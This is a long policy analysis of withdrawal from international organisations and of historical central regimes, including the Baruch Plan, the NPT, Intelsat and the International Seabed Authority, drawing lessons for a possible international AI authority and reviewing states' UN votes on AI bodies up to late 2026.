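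Organisations are more likely to collapse after a founder leaves, but the departure may be a symptom of decline. The Common Afro-Malagasy Economic Organization, a group of former French colonies, lost several founders in the 1960s and 1970s and ended in 1985. Disagreements over its purpose and its relations with France seem to have caused both the departures and the collapse. The link between founder exits and collapse also loses statistical significance when the study dates withdrawals by the year they took effect instead of the year they were announced.

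#### Why the exit of a powerful state looks harmless

The evidence that an exit by an economically powerful state protects the organisation is weak. An estimate so close to zero normally means that no organisation in the group died in the following year. The group contains only 100 withdrawals, and at the normal yearly risk there would be about an even chance of no deaths among them. The definition of "powerful" is also broad, covering any state in the top fifth of an organisation's members by GDP, or in the top three. In an organisation with 190 members, 38 states would qualify.

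Over a longer period, five of the 51 organisations that lost a powerful member died, compared with a quarter of all organisations. But an organisation has to last long enough to lose such a member, which makes this group look more durable. Powerful states may also stay in organisations they depend on and leave those they can do without. If the other members fear that an exit would be fatal, they may make concessions to prevent it, in which case the most damaging exits would never appear in the data.

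Some organisations recovered through reform. UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the mid-1990s. It cut staff and restructured, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark pledged extra money. The study cites this as an example of the remaining members banding together. UNIDO survived, but it gradually lost rich members, with Britain leaving in 2012 and Denmark in 2016.

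Commodity organisations may be a better guide to how an AI authority would fare. Australia produced 30% of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, when it announced in 1991 that it would leave the International Bauxite Association. The association was defunct by 1997. The International Tin Council tried to support the price of tin but could not stop non-members from producing too much, and it ceased to exist in 1990. These bodies needed their members to control most of the market. An AI authority would similarly need its members to control most frontier developers or advanced chips, so UNESCO's survival without the United States is weak evidence that an AI authority could survive without it.

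#### The earlier draft

In an earlier draft of *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that an organisation was about three times as likely to die when a third of its members left together. The effect is no longer significant in the published version, which links deaths to withdrawals in the previous year and drops two small organisations.

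One of the two excluded organisations was the Central Treaty Organization, a Cold War alliance that Iran, Pakistan and Turkey left in 1979, leaving Britain as the only member. The other was the Group of Three, which became a bilateral agreement between Colombia and Mexico after Venezuela left in 2006. Excluding them makes sense in a study of whether withdrawals weaken organisations that could have continued, because these withdrawals ended the organisations by definition. But an AI agreement could depend just as heavily on a few members. Under MIRI's later draft treaty, the United States and China would govern together, and the agreement would have little purpose if either left.

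In the published study, only 7% of the international organisations that died had lost a member to withdrawal in an earlier year. An AI agency could therefore keep all its members while they gradually stopped funding it, attending its meetings or following its rules.

### Whether more authority drives members out

Researchers disagree about whether organisations with more authority lose more members. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that they do, because a government that cannot block unwelcome decisions has a stronger reason to leave. They distinguish two kinds of authority:

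- Pooled authority means that members make binding decisions by majority vote, so a state can be outvoted.
- Delegated authority means that members hand tasks to the organisation's staff. They score it from 0 to 6, with three points for an independent secretariat and one each for monitoring, enforcement and settling disputes.

One study of withdrawals from 1945 to 2014 found that pooled authority roughly doubled the chance that a state would leave in a given year. It reports that the highest level of delegated authority made exit almost four times as likely as no delegation, although its main coefficient implies about 2.7 times. In either case, the baseline risk was very small. Delegation had no detectable effect during the Cold War. Both kinds of authority mattered more for democracies, whose voters can punish leaders for accepting unpopular decisions, and had no clear effect on autocracies.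 If this holds for AI, the United States would be more likely than China to leave a powerful agency.

In several tests, Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal by its members. Statistical comparisons of whole organisations, rather than individual memberships, also show no consistent link. They do show that organisations that can formally amend their treaties lose fewer members, and that those with majority voting may lose slightly more. An AI authority might therefore reduce the risk of exit by making its rules easier to revise and limiting the decisions on which a major power can be outvoted.

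No study settles whether giving an organisation more authority causes its members to leave. The studies mostly compare different organisations, and states may grant more authority where they already agree, which would hide any tendency of that authority to drive members out. The studies also leave out states that refuse to join because an organisation is too powerful. None of the organisations they cover could stop its members from developing a technology as valuable as frontier AI.

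### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. In a briefing published in March, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call a list of this length unprecedented but find it less sweeping than it looks. The United States belongs to about 90 formal organisations, and only a handful of them are on the list, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Most of the other bodies outside the UN are forums, coalitions, funds or programmes. The list also includes the United Nations University, which published the briefing. The United States can't leave the university because it has no member states.

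If one country formally withdraws from even a handful of international organisations in one day, that equals or exceeds the number of withdrawals the whole world usually makes in a year. The historical data end in 2022, so they cannot show whether the old rate still applies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that past clusters of withdrawals occurred during geopolitical upheaval and that the present one may be similar.

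The United States stayed in the UN and the World Bank but left much weaker bodies, including the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so the list does not support the claim that states mainly leave powerful organisations. However, the United States has a veto in the Security Council and the largest share of votes at the World Bank, so it may tolerate authority that it largely controls. An AI agency might keep the United States as a member by giving it similar privileges, but other members would then have more reason to object.

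The order also fits the bargaining account poorly. A state that wants reform would probably concentrate on organisations that matter to it, but the order mostly covers smaller bodies where the United States has less influence and whose work on development, the environment and gender the administration opposes. A future government might rejoin some of them, and the present one could still reverse some withdrawals during their notice periods.

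It is too early to tell how the abandoned organisations will cope. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the American departure from the World Health Organization may have helped the remaining members agree on a pandemic treaty, because they no longer had to accommodate an outlier. Nobody can know what they would have agreed to if the United States had stayed. An AI treaty reached without the United States would also leave out many of the companies it most needed to cover.

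### When dissatisfied states found rival bodies

Some states leave one organisation and build another. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas give the example of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger. African regional organisations suspended all three after military coups, and the three states then left the Economic Community of West African States and set up their own alliance. More often, the founders of a rival body keep their old memberships, so their dissatisfaction does not appear in withdrawal figures.

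Germany, Denmark and Spain led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009, partly because they thought the International Energy Agency favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power, but they remained members of the older agency. Johannes Urpelainen and Thijs Van de Graaf attribute such overlapping bodies to "institutional capture", in which an existing organisation serves interests that a dissatisfied government does not share. An AI agency could provoke the same response if other governments thought a few American companies had captured it.

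Unequal influence can also lead states to create rival organisations. In *Angling for Influence* (2021), a study of development banks founded since 1944, Tyler Pratt found that states were more likely to create new ones when voting power in existing institutions no longer matched the real distribution of power. Established members could in theory prevent this by giving rising states more votes, but the two sides often fail to agree on how many. This is a reason for an international AI organisation to have a rule for adjusting votes as capabilities change. China, which has proposed its own AI organisation, would be the most obvious state to benefit.

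A credible alternative can also force an existing organisation to reform. Phillip Lipscy argues in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that institutions adapt faster when members can easily get the same service elsewhere. The World Bank, which competes with many other sources of development lending, adjusted to Japan's rise faster than the International Monetary Fund, which has fewer competitors in lending to countries in a currency crisis. An AI body that only tested models would be easy to replace, so it would have to respond to complaints. One that controlled access to the best chips could ignore complaints for longer, until another supplier caught up.

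An international organisation can survive the creation of a rival. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research suggesting that overlap with other institutions can help an organisation last longer. The World Bank kept its members after China's Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in 2016, although Britain, France and Germany were among the new bank's 57 founding members. Qian, Vreeland and Zhao later found that the developing countries among those founders took on fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects.

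Two development banks can coexist because a country can borrow from both without breaking either one's rules. Two AI bodies that shared research or tested models could coexist in the same way. But if they licensed training runs, a developer refused by the stricter body could apply to the other, so the stricter limit would bind only those who chose to accept it.

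## How earlier central regimes held or split

Four attempts to put a technology or a natural resource under one worldwide authority help show what organisations asked of their members and what members built after leaving, which counts of withdrawals do not record. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put nuclear energy under international ownership, but governments never adopted it. The nuclear regime that followed asked much less of states, and almost all of them joined. Intelsat ran a single global satellite network until regional and private competitors emerged. The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, but since 2025 one of its contractors has been seeking permission from the United States instead.

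### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. Only the United States then had nuclear weapons. American advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own or control the world's uranium supply and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Governments would still carry out safer activities, such as running small research reactors.

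The advisers had a practical reason for preferring ownership to inspection. The same plants can make fuel for power stations and explosives for bombs, so an inspector at a national plant would have to judge what its operators intended. If the authority alone could lawfully run such plants, finding a national one would prove a violation. A ban on all private training runs above a certain size would have the same advantage over a rule that allowed safe runs and forbade dangerous ones.

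Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, made it stricter. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and none could use its UN Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

Five days after Baruch's speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain.

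The Soviet Union had good reason to expect to lose votes in the new authority. The UN commission had twelve members, and the Soviet Union could rely on only one of the others, Poland. When the commission voted on the American plan at the end of 1946, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. An authority with a similar membership could have made decisions about Soviet mines and power stations over Soviet objections.

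The two governments also could not agree on who should take the first risk. Under Baruch's proposal, foreign inspectors would have learned where Soviet industry and military sites were while the United States still had its bombs. Even after destroying them, the United States would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if it required one side to reveal its data centres before the other had stopped training.

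A milder plan might have failed too. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years, but it tested its first bomb in August 1949. The Americans therefore thought they were offering to share a long monopoly, but they were asking the Soviet government to give up a weapon it expected to have soon.

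Rivalry between the two blocs is only part of the explanation. Britain voted for the plan, but in August 1946 the US Congress passed a law that cut off nuclear cooperation even with allies. In January 1947 the British government secretly decided to build its own bomb. The UN commission stopped work in 1948 without putting any controls in place.

### The nuclear regime that almost every state joined

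President Eisenhower revived the idea of an international agency in 1953, in a much weaker form. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957, helps members use nuclear energy and checks that they do not divert material to weapons, but it does not own uranium mines or run nuclear plants. Its board, now 35 states, reserves seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology and decides most questions by simple majority. No member has a veto on the board, but the board can only report a serious violation to the Security Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes. The Soviet Union therefore kept the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove, and it joined the IAEA at the start.

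The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, gave the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a much larger task. It lets the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament. All other parties promise to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections, and they receive access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 190 states have joined.

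The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took decades to reach near-universal membership. Fewer than 100 states had joined by 1975. France and China, two of the five states the treaty favours as recognised nuclear powers, stayed out until 1992. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined in 1991, and Brazil held out until 1998. An assessment in the treaty's fifth year would have found most of the important doubters still outside it.

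In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty only partly explains why there are so few. Many states that could have built a bomb, such as West Germany and Japan, were under American military protection. When South Korea tried to buy a plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States pressed it to give up the purchase. Members might likewise stay in an AI authority mainly because they depended on one of its leading states for their defence.

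India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons, although Israel does not confirm this. (South Sudan, which has no nuclear programme, also never joined.) India objected to the treaty's unequal terms. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Exporting countries responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the group exempted India from one of its main rules. This let India buy reactors and fuel without giving up its weapons or joining the NPT. After waiting more than thirty years, a strong country outside the treaty had obtained much of what the treaty offered its members, which made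 membership look less worthwhile for everyone else.

The regime also had to deal with members that cheated. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq ran a large weapons programme elsewhere. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Accepting it is voluntary, so the agency became more demanding without forcing reluctant members to leave.

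#### North Korea's two announcements

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors then found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. A month later North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the treaty.

After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its decision to leave the NPT one day before its three months' notice ran out. It left the IAEA in June 1994 but remained in the NPT. In October it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil. Its first announcement of withdrawal had therefore worked as a bargaining tactic, although the reactors never operated.

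The agreement broke down in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. Many governments doubted that this was lawful, but the parties never ruled on it. At a meeting that spring, the chair held North Korea's nameplate so that the parties did not have to decide whether North Korea was still a member.

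The Security Council imposed broad sanctions on North Korea only after the country tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, because China and Russia had been unwilling to go further before then. Returning the veto to the great powers had made the regime easier to join, but it also delayed the response to the only party that announced its withdrawal.

Accurate inspection helped to cause the North Korean crisis. A government with nothing to hide has little reason to leave when inspectors ask to see more. Better verification of an AI agreement might therefore lead secret violators to withdraw openly, in which case withdrawals would rise because inspection was working. No other party left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the two decades after North Korea's 2003 withdrawal. South Korea and Japan had the most reason to reconsider their membership, and both relied on the United States to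 deter an attack.

### Intelsat and its competitors

Communications satellites were useful to all governments. In 1964 a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to build and own a single global system for telephone and television signals. Its first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965.

Members held votes in proportion to their investment. Comsat, an American company that Congress had created for the purpose, began with 61% and also managed the system. New members would dilute that share, but the founding agreement did not let it fall below about half. The United States could therefore block any decision, but on important questions Comsat needed the support of a few other members with a further 12.5% of the votes.

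Western Europe accepted this because it had no competitive rocket or satellite and because the arrangement was temporary. The founders had promised to negotiate permanent terms within a few years, when the Europeans expected to be stronger. The permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied each member's share to its use of the system and capped any member's votes at 40%. By the 1980s, the American share had fallen to about a quarter.

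The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat. It launched its own communications satellite in the same month as Early Bird, so it did not need Intelsat's technology, and it made so few international calls that it would have had only a tiny share of the votes. In 1971 it founded Intersputnik with eight allied states, each with one vote. Intersputnik remained much smaller than Intelsat, and the Soviet Union joined Intelsat in 1991, shortly before its own collapse.

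#### Weak rules against other systems

Intelsat's members could build separate international satellite systems if they first consulted the organisation. Its assembly then judged whether the new system might interfere with Intelsat's signals or cause Intelsat significant economic harm. But its findings were only recommendations, so members could ignore them.

The United States had a stronger means of protecting the single system, because it controlled the rockets. In the 1970s it agreed to launch the French and West German Symphonie satellites only if they were used for experiments and not to sell commercial services. American control of launches protected Intelsat for a few years, but the restriction helped convince European governments that they needed their own rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. Export controls on AI chips give China a similar reason to build its own supply chain.

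Arab countries founded Arabsat in 1976, and European countries founded Eutelsat in 1977. Most of the states involved stayed in Intelsat and used both systems. The rival bodies did not lead to withdrawals, and the global network kept working.

The United States, Intelsat's largest member, then undermined the arrangement it had designed. In 1984 President Reagan decided that private international satellite systems were in the American national interest. PanAmSat, an American company, launched its first satellite in 1988, the same year the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened. In 2000 Congress passed a law that threatened to restrict Intelsat's business in the United States unless it privatised, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure poorer countries kept their connections.

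Falling costs explain much of why Intelsat lost its monopoly. One shared system made sense when satellites were scarce and expensive and few countries could launch them. Similarly, in Alesina and Spolaore's model, a lower fixed cost leads to more and smaller countries. Intelsat's monopoly could have ended without any dispute over its powers, although American enthusiasm for competition ended it sooner.

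#### Intelsat as a model for an AI project

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, recommends Intelsat as a precedent for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Earlier proposals had mostly looked to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or to CERN. Forethought argues that AGI would mainly have commercial uses, so a commercial organisation owned by governments is a closer match than a military or scientific one.

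A companion proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, includes a draft treaty. The proposal is meant to give the project a monopoly on developing AGI, in law or in practice, while preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project and vote according to their stakes, with the United States holding 52%. Members would ban frontier training outside the project and divide control of the computing power and the trained models. The United States might accept this arrangement because others would share the cost.

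The voting rule follows Intelsat's early years, when other members accepted American control because they had no alternative. But they accepted it for less than a decade. In an AGI project, the first few years could matter most, and a promise to renegotiate later would help the other members little if the United States had already gained a decisive advantage. If they insisted on an early 40% cap on the American vote share, the United States would have less reason to join.

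Intelsat is also a poor precedent for a monopoly. It never had a monopoly in the Soviet bloc, its rules against competing systems were only advisory, and its leading member eventually licensed competitors. None of this did much harm, because a second satellite network only took some of Intelsat's customers. A second AGI project could be dangerous in itself and would pressure the first to hurry, so an AGI monopoly would fail if it had as many competitors as Intelsat did.

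Each country that joined Intelsat gave the existing members another country to call, which made membership more attractive as the network grew. An AGI project might lack this incentive, since a government using an AI model benefits little when another country gets access to it and may lose a competitive advantage. Intelsat also did not have to keep its technology secret. One reader objected on a forum page for the proposal *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology spreading, and that this alone might make such a project undesirable. Dividing a model's weights among several countries would reduce the risk that one of them misuses the model, but it would give spies more places from which to steal the weights.

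### The International Seabed Authority

Lumps of rock rich in nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese lie on the seabed in parts of the deep Pacific. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) declared seabed minerals beyond national jurisdiction to be the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim them, and nobody may mine them without a contract from the International Seabed Authority. The convention also provided for the Enterprise, a mining business that the Authority would run on behalf of all countries.

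The United States voted against the convention, and President Reagan refused to sign it. The original terms limited production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land. They required mining companies to sell their technology to the Enterprise and did not guarantee the United States a seat on the Authority's governing Council. After some years, a three-quarters majority could have changed the mining rules for every member, including those that voted against the change. Britain and West Germany did not sign either.

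These countries built a looser arrangement. The United States had already passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980, as a temporary measure while negotiations continued. It lets the government license American citizens and companies to mine the international seabed. Several other industrial countries passed similar laws, and in 1984 eight of them agreed not to license overlapping areas. They didn't need a central body for this because only a few companies were interested.

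#### The concessions of 1994

By late 1993 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect, but almost all of them were developing countries. The Authority would have opened without the states that had the money and technology to mine. Governments therefore negotiated an agreement in 1994 that, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), addressed difficulties developed countries had raised.

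The agreement removed the production limits and the compulsory sale of technology. It required the Enterprise to begin operating through joint ventures on commercial terms, without money from members. It guaranteed the United States a Council seat if it joined, and let groups of states with similar interests, such as the main consumers of the metals, block Council decisions. Germany joined in 1994, Japan and France in 1996, and Britain in 1997.

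The United States signed the agreement, but the Senate has never voted on whether to join. In July 2026, members elected Italy to the Council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States became a member. The Authority has more than 170 members and has made concessions to the United States on almost every objection it raised in 1982, but the United States has still not joined.

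It was easier to concede so much because nobody was about to start mining. Metal prices had fallen since the 1970s, and the profits in dispute might never exist. The United States returned to its 1980 law once demand for battery metals and fear of dependence on China made the minerals look valuable. A settlement reached while a technology is unprofitable may not last once the technology becomes profitable, which is a problem for any plan to agree on AI rules before the stakes are clear.

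#### The Metals Company turns to the United States

The Metals Company is a Canadian firm that has never mined commercially. Two of its subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the International Seabed Authority for areas between Hawaii and Mexico. According to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*, the contracts date from 2011 and 2012, each covers about 75,000 square kilometres, and the sponsoring states, Nauru and Tonga, are responsible for making the companies obey international law.

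Exploration contracts do not allow commercial mining, and the Authority has been writing rules for commercial mining since 2014. In 2021 Nauru used a provision of the 1994 agreement that gave the Authority two years to finish them, but the deadline passed without any rules. Some members want to start mining soon, while 46 countries now support a moratorium or a pause because so little is known about deep-sea life. Many contractors have slowed their exploration, which they blame on the missing rules.

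In March 2025 the company said it would apply to the United States instead. The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. A month later President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under the 1980 law. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the permits, changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company did so the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.

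Only American citizens and companies can hold these permits, so the applicant is an American subsidiary. Its sister companies hold contracts from the Authority that cover part of the area it wants. The company could therefore change regulators by filing papers, without choosing a new site. Greenpeace told the Authority's Council that data collected under the international contracts had directly informed the American applications. An AI developer could similarly learn to build a model under one authority and then use that knowledge under another.

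The company has kept its place in the international regime and defended its rights before the regime's own court, while asking the United States for permission to mine outside it. When the Authority opened an inquiry in 2025 into whether contractors were keeping their obligations, the company's two subsidiaries took it to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 the tribunal's seabed chamber ordered the Authority to treat the subsidiaries fairly and tell them more about the case against them. The inquiry could continue.

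Days later the Council extended the contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary for five years, because the subsidiary had met the renewal criteria. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) quotes Greenpeace's Louisa Casson, who called the extension a dangerous precedent. France, Germany and other members said it would not limit what the Authority could do once the inquiry ended. Cancelling the contract would have ended the Council's main legal hold over the subsidiary without stopping the American application, but renewing it let the company keep a second route to the same minerals.

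The Authority's members also considered a stronger response, which was to ask the tribunal for an advisory opinion on mining outside the convention, but they reached no consensus. The American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, so developing countries would lose part of what the convention promised them. But many members contribute little to the system they defend, and 49 are at least two years behind on their payments.

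#### The position in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, nobody had an American permit for commercial mining of the international seabed. NOAA was due to decide that month whether to certify The Metals Company's application, according to the company's *TMC Provides Third Quarter 2026 Corporate Update* (2026). Certification means that the applicant has the money and skills for the project and that its plan meets the legal requirements. An environmental review and a final decision on the permit would follow. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) overstated the December decision by reporting that NOAA would decide on the licence and permit by the middle of the month. The company expects to have the permit before it tests its collection system at sea in the last quarter of 2027.

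American courts may delay this. NOAA has already certified the company's separate application for exploration only, and conservation groups sued in September. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says the agency did not let the public see the relevant documents. Meanwhile, the Authority's Council will not resume work on its mining rules until March 2027. Three other companies have applied for American exploration licences, and nine are reportedly in talks with the government, so others may take the same route as The Metals Company.

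Even with an American permit, the company would need Japan's cooperation under its current plan. It intends to process its first minerals at an existing plant there because its own plant in Texas may not be ready. Japan belongs to the Authority, and the convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals obtained outside its rules. Japan could therefore refuse the cargo, although it wants the metals and depends on the United States for its defence. The Authority has no ships or police to stop a mining vessel, so its best chance of enforcing its rules may be through the governments of the company's suppliers and customers.

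### How far the four cases carry over to AI

The cases differ most clearly in how much power the strongest states had to accept from others.

| Regime | Could others overrule the strongest states? | What refusers built | How the regime responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, on punishment | National nuclear weapons | It never took effect |
| IAEA and NPT | Not on punishment | Weapons programmes outside the treaty | Export controls and voluntary extra inspections |
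| Intelsat | Not at first; after 1973, no member had more than 40% of votes | Soviet, regional and private systems | It tolerated them and then became a company |
| Seabed Authority | Yes, under the terms of 1982 | National licensing laws | It rewrote its terms in 1994 |

In every case, a state with a good alternative refused terms that would have let others outvote it on something it valued. When the founders protected the great powers, as in the NPT, membership grew, but the regime depended on them to act against violations. The United States stayed outside the Seabed Authority even after gaining that protection, so voting rights were not the only obstacle.

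The nuclear cases resemble AI most closely on verification, because both technologies depend on large facilities and on materials or components that few countries produce. But a state could give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, whereas the same AI model may be both dangerous and profitable. Model weights are also easy to copy, unlike plutonium, and companies rather than governments build most frontier systems. Estimates based on the NPT's record would therefore probably overstate how many states would accept a strict limit on frontier AI.

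Intelsat is closer to AI in its commerce and falling costs, but gives little guidance on danger. The seabed case is the closest match for a company that wants a more permissive regulator. It also shows how much such a company depends on a state, since The Metals Company could bypass the Authority because the most powerful country in the world was willing to license it. A developer that moved to a small country outside an AI agreement would have much less protection if members cut off its chips. Seabed mining, however, takes place where no state is sovereign. Every data centre on land is in some country's territory, so an AI authority would have to persuade host governments to let it act there.

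These cases are also easy to cherry-pick. A critic of centralisation could cite the Baruch Plan and the seabed regime, while a supporter could cite the NPT and Intelsat's first twenty years. Forethought modelled a joint AI project on a commercial organisation that worked well, which is a reasonable way to get design ideas but a poor way to estimate the design's chance of success. Central regimes would look more durable if the list included the ozone treaty or the civil aviation agency, and less durable if it included the whaling commission.

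Whether a central regime seems to have held or split can depend as much on the date chosen as on the case chosen. The seabed regime looked broken in 1985, repaired in 1997 and at risk again in 2026, while the NPT looked much weaker in 1975 than in 1998. A fair estimate of how often central regimes split would require listing all of them, including failed proposals, and judging each at the same age. Nobody has compiled such a list for regimes that control a technology.

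## How states have responded to international AI bodies

No central AI authority exists yet for states to leave. Since 2024, however, governments have voted on a UN scientific panel, signed or refused to sign several declarations, and founded a Chinese-led organisation and an American-led partnership. These choices are the closest evidence of how states respond to the prospect of a central authority, although most of them required governments to give up very little.

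### How the United States turned against UN oversight

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. The United States led the drafting of the text, which promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). More than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the resolution.

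American policy changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. At the Paris AI Action Summit that February, the United States and Britain refused to sign the main declaration, which was meant to promote open, inclusive and sustainable AI, according to *The new AI world order emerges in Paris* (2025). About sixty countries signed, including China. The two refusals had different motives. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the declaration gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security, so it was not refusing in order to avoid a strong central authority.

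In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created by consensus a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where all 193 member states can discuss policy. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States demanded a vote the same day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI bodies too, but did not.

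A month later, at a Security Council debate on AI, the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control the technology. The Stimson Center's *AI on the agenda* notes a change in tone from earlier American statements. In October, the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) repeated the position, describing efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies as counterproductive.

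In November 2025 the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, having voted for a similar one in 2024. The resolution asked states to study the risks and discuss them at a three-day meeting. In its *Explanation of vote*, the United States warned that this could lead to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology".

In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the General Assembly's appointment of members to the scientific panel. An American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. At a summit in New Delhi the same month, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios said that his government "totally" rejected global governance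 of AI, AFP reported in *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The United States still discusses AI with other governments. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues and said that talks with allies about national security threats were continuing (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*, 2026). In July, the government also sent an official to the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva, which Tanner, Kerry and colleagues describe as working-level participation in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). A state that votes against a body may therefore still attend its meetings.

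### Who votes with whom at the UN

| Subject of the resolution | Date | For, against, abstaining | Known votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and trustworthy AI | March 2024 | No vote | None |
| Creating the panel and dialogue | August 2025 | No vote | None |
| Military AI (committee) | November 2025 | 166, 5, 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in the command of nuclear weapons | Late 2025 | 118, 9, 44 | Argentina, Britain, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
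| Appointing the panel's members | February 2026 | 117, 2, 2 | Paraguay, United States |
| Russian text on the panel and dialogue (committee) | November 2026 | 79, 57, 42 or 47 | United States, Canada, Japan, Norway, Switzerland, Paraguay and others |

The two UN votes on military AI did not follow alliances. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, emphasises that Russia and the United States opposed both resolutions. According to the UN voting record, the nine states that opposed the resolution demanding human control over nuclear weapons included six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states. Many of the states the resolution would constrain most therefore opposed it, regardless of bloc.

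The vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI did not follow alliances. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine abstained because it suspected that the Russian expert had a conflict of interest, not because it objected to the panel.

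The vote of November 2026 looks more like a contest between blocs. Russia proposed the text in the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors. Its title mentions only support for the panel and the dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026). But the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military uses, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Russia promoted this UN role in civilian AI a year after voting against UN resolutions on military AI.

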